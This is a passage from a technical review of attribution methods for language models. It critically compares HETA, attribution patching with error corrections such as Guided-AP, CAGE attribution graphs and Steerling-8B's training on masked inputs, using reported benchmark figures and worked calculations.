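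HETA barely leads on ordinary deletion tests. With GPT-J on LongRA, removing tokens in order of their scores gave an AOPC of 0.60 for HETA, 0.59 for GiLOT, a method based on optimal transport, 0.57 for ReAgent and 0.52 for integrated gradients. The stated standard deviation is below 0.04, so HETA and GiLOT may be equally good. On the same model and dataset, however, HETA's Soft-NC was more than five times that of integrated gradients. Because the size of HETA's advantage depends so heavily on the metric, it is a poor guide to how much more faithful HETA's scores are.

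For the deletion results, the paper defines its most-relevant-first measure as the area under the probability curve and treats high values as good. But removing important tokens should make the probability fall quickly and leave a small area, so HETA's score of 44.0 would be the worst of the six methods. The intended measure was probably the area above the curve. The paper also reports that tests with retrained models gave the same ranking, but it provides no numbers.

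Another claimed advantage is that HETA's results change by less than 1% when the temperature and other sampling settings vary, while the baselines change by 2% to 5%. Sampling settings affect which token the model generates, but once the prompt and the target are fixed, they don't enter the calculation of a gradient or a KL divergence. The experiment may measure how stable each method's results are across different targets, but it isn't evidence that HETA's formula removes a dependence that the other methods have.

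### The cost of HETA

HETA needs one masked run and m Hessian-vector products for every token in the prompt. Yet Pramanik and colleagues report that it takes about 1.4 times as long as gradient or masking methods. Huang and Chan found that masking takes far longer than gradient methods, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

They report these figures for GPT-J with prompts of 1,024 tokens on one A100 GPU:

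| Version | AOPC | Seconds per 1,000 prompts | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.61 | 455 | 53.2 |
| Low-rank Hessian | 0.59 | 330 | 41.6 |
| Windows | 0.55 | 295 | 34.1 |
| Low-rank Hessian and windows | 0.58 | 245 | 31.7 |

If the relative figures are right, the approximations lose little accuracy, but the absolute times are much too short for the method as described. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so masking each of 1,024 tokens in turn requires about 13 quadrillion operations. At the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, that takes 40 seconds per prompt, or about 20 if the model reuses its work on the text before the masked token. The reported time per prompt is less than half a second, including the curvature calculation. The paper also reports the same 455 seconds for prompts of 512 tokens, although halving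 the length should cut the masking time to about a quarter.

Both oddities could be explained if most of the prompts were much shorter than the stated lengths, but then 512-token windows would have nothing to split and could hardly have reduced the time from 455 to 295 seconds.

The memory figures for Llama-3.1-70B raise a similar question. Its weights take up about 140 GB at 16 bits each, but the reported peak is between 49.7 and 74.5 GB on a single GPU. Pramanik and colleagues must have compressed the weights or kept some of them off that GPU, but they don't describe doing either.

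The HETA paper links to its code and curated paragraphs, so other researchers could rerun the ablations and timings. No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

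## Other ways to join gradients with measured interventions

HETA computes a curvature score and a masking score for every token, then adds them. Researchers can also use gradients to choose which components to measure, so that the final score of an important component is its exact effect.

### Rank first, then measure

Kramár and colleagues patch the K components with the largest gradient estimates and use the exact results to remove false positives. False negatives, such as head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small, fall below the cut-off, so they aren't patched and their estimates stay uncorrected. AtP* moves some of these components up the ranking but may still miss others.

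Patching random subsets of the remaining components puts an upper limit on what the ranking missed:

1. Draw a random set, including each remaining component with probability p. Patch the whole set at once and record the change in output.
2. Repeat with many sets. For each component, subtract the average change for sets without it from the average for sets with it. If effects add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect.
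3. Choose a threshold θ and use a t-test to ask, for each component, whether its true effect could be as large as θ.
4. Report the smallest θ that the data rule out for every component at the chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

Each run provides evidence about every remaining component, which makes the check practical. In one test on a single prompt pair with K = 1,024, the limit settled fairly early near the largest missed effect. In another test, which covered many prompts and had no large miss, the limit kept falling as the number of runs grew.

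The limit applies only to components taken one at a time. Suppose patching two redundant components together lowers the output by 1, but patching either alone doesn't change it. If p is 0.01, the calculation gives each component an effect of 0.01, which is the chance that the other is in the same set, so both look negligible.

### Learning from the gradient's errors

An exact patch also shows how far off the gradient estimate was. Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, uses these errors to correct the estimates for unpatched components. It relies on errors that many components share. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's neurons had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

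On a single prompt, with a budget of 256 patches per layer, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient estimate for every neuron and sort the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Patch eight random neurons from each group, 64 in total, and subtract each estimate from the exact effect.
3. Add the median of these 64 errors to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

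The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. Suppose five neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, a total of 0.72. Shifting all five estimates by the median, 0.03, reduces the total to 0.59, while shifting them by the mean, 0.144, raises it to 0.91. In the experiments, the median outperformed the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

The baseline uses the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's mean absolute error was than the baseline's.

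| Model | Name-swap prompts | Factual prompts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The median error must come from a random sample of neurons, because neurons with large estimates have unusual errors that don't represent the rest. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the top-ranked neurons instead, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of the nine settings and nearly doubled the error on Gemma's name-swap prompts.

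However, the errors were already small. In the earlier comparison on Gemma's name-swap prompts, patching the top-ranked neurons reduced the gradient's error from 1.47% to 1.29% of the total effect, while Guided-AP reduced it to 0.95%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can't change the order of those estimates. Guided-AP is therefore useful for estimating the effects of thousands of neurons accurately, but offers little help in finding the most important ones.

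Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy required. Plain patching needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the average error on Gemma's name-swap prompts below 1%, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, plain patching reached 1% with 32 patches in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%. The gradient alone met a 2% target on all three tasks, with no patches.

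Rounding also matters at this scale. Every effect is measured relative to the same unpatched run, so a rounding error in that run shifts all the effects equally and looks like a shared gradient error. When Zhang and colleagues judged the same estimates against effects computed with a higher-precision output layer, the gain on Gemma's name-swap prompts fell from 17% to 10%, but it recovered to 16% when the patches used for the correction also had the higher precision. This suggests that rounding in the output layer isn't the main cause of the shared errors. The rest of the model stayed at ordinary precision, so the test doesn't rule out rounding elsewhere.

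### Reusing the errors on other prompts

The error in a component's gradient estimate also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. To correct for it, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, starting with the heads that had the largest gradient estimates. They then estimated each head's average effect over 100 new prompts, without patching any of them, by adding the head's mean error on the calibration prompts to its average gradient estimate on the new ones.

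On factual prompts, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the calibration had measured only 13% and 18% of the heads. Using the measured effects as the averages gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the gradient, presumably because the gradient already captures much of how an effect varies between prompts.

The same correction raised the error by 52% on name-swap prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and did not clearly reduce it on subject–verb agreement. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. The calibration measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, so the errors there may not have been typical.

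Calibration errors can also help choose which heads to patch on a new prompt, but this requires the size of each error rather than its sign. A head with an error of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half is well worth patching, even though its average error is zero.

This second use was less successful. With 16 patches per prompt and the calibration work spread over a projected 10,000 prompts, learned selection reduced the error by 12% on name-swap prompts in Qwen3-8B. But it raised the error by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B and by about 20% on factual prompts in both models. For 1,000 prompts, plain ranking did better in 108 of 120 comparisons and learned selection in none. Correcting averages takes fewer prompts to make up for the calibration work, roughly 500 to 2,700 in the settings where it helps.

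### Following influence through generated text

Exact measurements can still miss a source if the model has already copied its information into the response. In the earlier example of the man born in 1990, masking the document barely affects the later sentence about his age.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by scoring the generated text as well as the prompt. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), can start from almost any attribution method:

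1. For each generated sentence, score every earlier sentence, whether it comes from the prompt or the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to one.
3. Treat the scores as weights on links from earlier sentences to later ones. Multiply the weights along each route from a prompt sentence to the sentence being explained, then add up the routes.

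If A is the matrix of weights and I is the identity matrix, the totals are

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The sum ends because links only run forwards in the text. Suppose the sentence about 1990 has a weight of 0.9 on the document and 0.1 on the question. The sentence about his age has weights of 0.05 on the document, 0.15 on the question and 0.8 on the sentence about 1990. The document's total is then 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 and the question's is 0.23, whereas direct scores alone would rank the question above the document.

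Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen 3 (4B and 8B) with three datasets. In Facts, the model must list three of nine claims. Math contains word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and MorehopQA contains questions that need several steps of reasoning. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, highest-scoring first, and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability, where lower is better. The table gives this area for Qwen 3 8B, with direct attribution first and CAGE second.

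| Base method | MorehopQA | Facts | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| KL divergence | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
| Log-probability drop | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

CAGE beat direct attribution in every faithfulness comparison, across five base methods and two versions of the test. The average gain was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. The 40% in the paper's abstract is the average gain on another measure, of whether the necessary sentences in Math receive roughly equal shares of the score. KL scores did better than log-probability drops before tracing in all twelve combinations of model and dataset on this version of the test, but the drops did better in eight of them after tracing.

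How to interpret CAGE's gains depends on which probability the test measures, and the paper's description is ambiguous. If the test measures the probability of the explained sentence, with the earlier response left in place, direct log-probability drops should be close to the best possible scores, and CAGE could hardly improve on them by 25%, as it does on MorehopQA. The test therefore probably measures the probability of the whole response. If so, direct scores for the whole response would be a fairer baseline than direct scores for its last sentence.

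The second step of CAGE also discards useful information. It normalises the attribution scores for each generated sentence to sum to one, even if the model would have written the sentence without the prompt, so facts the model recalled from memory are still attributed to a source. Removing the normalisation worsened the results for log-probability drops on Qwen 3 8B, from 0.186 to 0.212 in a smaller test, but slightly improved them for a method that multiplies attention by integrated gradients.

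### Training the model on masked inputs

Madsen and colleagues argue that no scoring method can fully solve these problems in an ordinary model. Ordinary training does not make a model nearly linear over the distance to a missing token, as gradient scores require, or teach it to handle an artificial mask. Their definition of faithfulness, given in the first section, therefore requires both that the scores predict the effects of interventions to within a tolerance (agreement) and that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs (validity).

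A score can meet either condition without the other. A drop measured with a zero vector perfectly predicts the effect of that same intervention, but it fails validity because the input is unfamiliar to the model. In the two-sentence prompt, a familiar mask would satisfy validity, but two scores of 0.048 would still not predict the joint drop of 3.05.

The model, Steerling-8B, is trained on text split into blocks of 64 tokens. Training replaces a random share of each block with a mask token, and the model predicts the original tokens. Each token can attend to any token in its own block or an earlier one. Instruction tuning masks parts of the user's message as well as the reply, so that incomplete prompts stay in the training distribution.

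Madsen and colleagues compute integrated gradients along a path from the mask embedding to the real token. Training includes both ends of this path but no blends of them, so the path does not lie entirely within the training distribution, contrary to their claim. Their formula moves one token at a time, so, like sequential IG, it only reproduces the effect of masking that token. One extra forward pass would give the same result without any blends.

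The best evidence that familiarity matters comes from steering, a different intervention. Steerling-8B represents its predictions partly through named concepts, and adding a concept's direction to its hidden states steers it. After pretraining, which included no such edits, roughly a third of concepts never activated, however strong the edit. Madsen and colleagues then compared two 10-billion-token training runs, one of which included short phases of training with these edits. Those phases raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2 and the presence of the intended concept from 1.21 to 1.24, with little change on ordinary benchmarks. Their four interpretability measures all concern concepts, so they don't measure how well the input scores predict the effects of masking.

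Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 12 points below the mean of five comparable models.

These comparisons don't isolate the performance loss from masked training, because the models also differ in data and computation. The controlled scaling experiments add or remove the concept layer, so they measure how much that layer reduces performance. Heavy masking does seem harmful. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall during pretraining once the schedule masked about half the tokens. In a later 10-billion-token comparison, accuracy was 41.6% with masking rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and 28.0% with rates around 80%.

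### What each design requires

| Design | Requirements | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, then patch | Weights, gradients and one run per patched component | Gradient overestimates |
| Guided-AP | The same, plus a random sample of patches or a set of calibration prompts | Gradient errors shared by many components or prompts |
| CAGE with masking scores | Probabilities for a given text and one run per sentence of the prompt and response | Influence that passes through generated text |
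| Training on masked inputs | A newly trained model, then gradients or one run per token | Reactions to unfamiliar masks |

Of these methods, only CAGE can work without access to the weights, provided the model's operator reports probabilities for text the user supplies. Masking one sentence and running the model on the full text gives the changes for every later sentence at once, so tracing adds only one run per generated sentence.

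The designs can be combined, but none of them solves redundancy. In the two-sentence prompt, each sentence's drop is still 0.048 with exact measurement and a familiar mask. CAGE would turn the two drops into weights of 0.5 each, which would hide how small the drops are.
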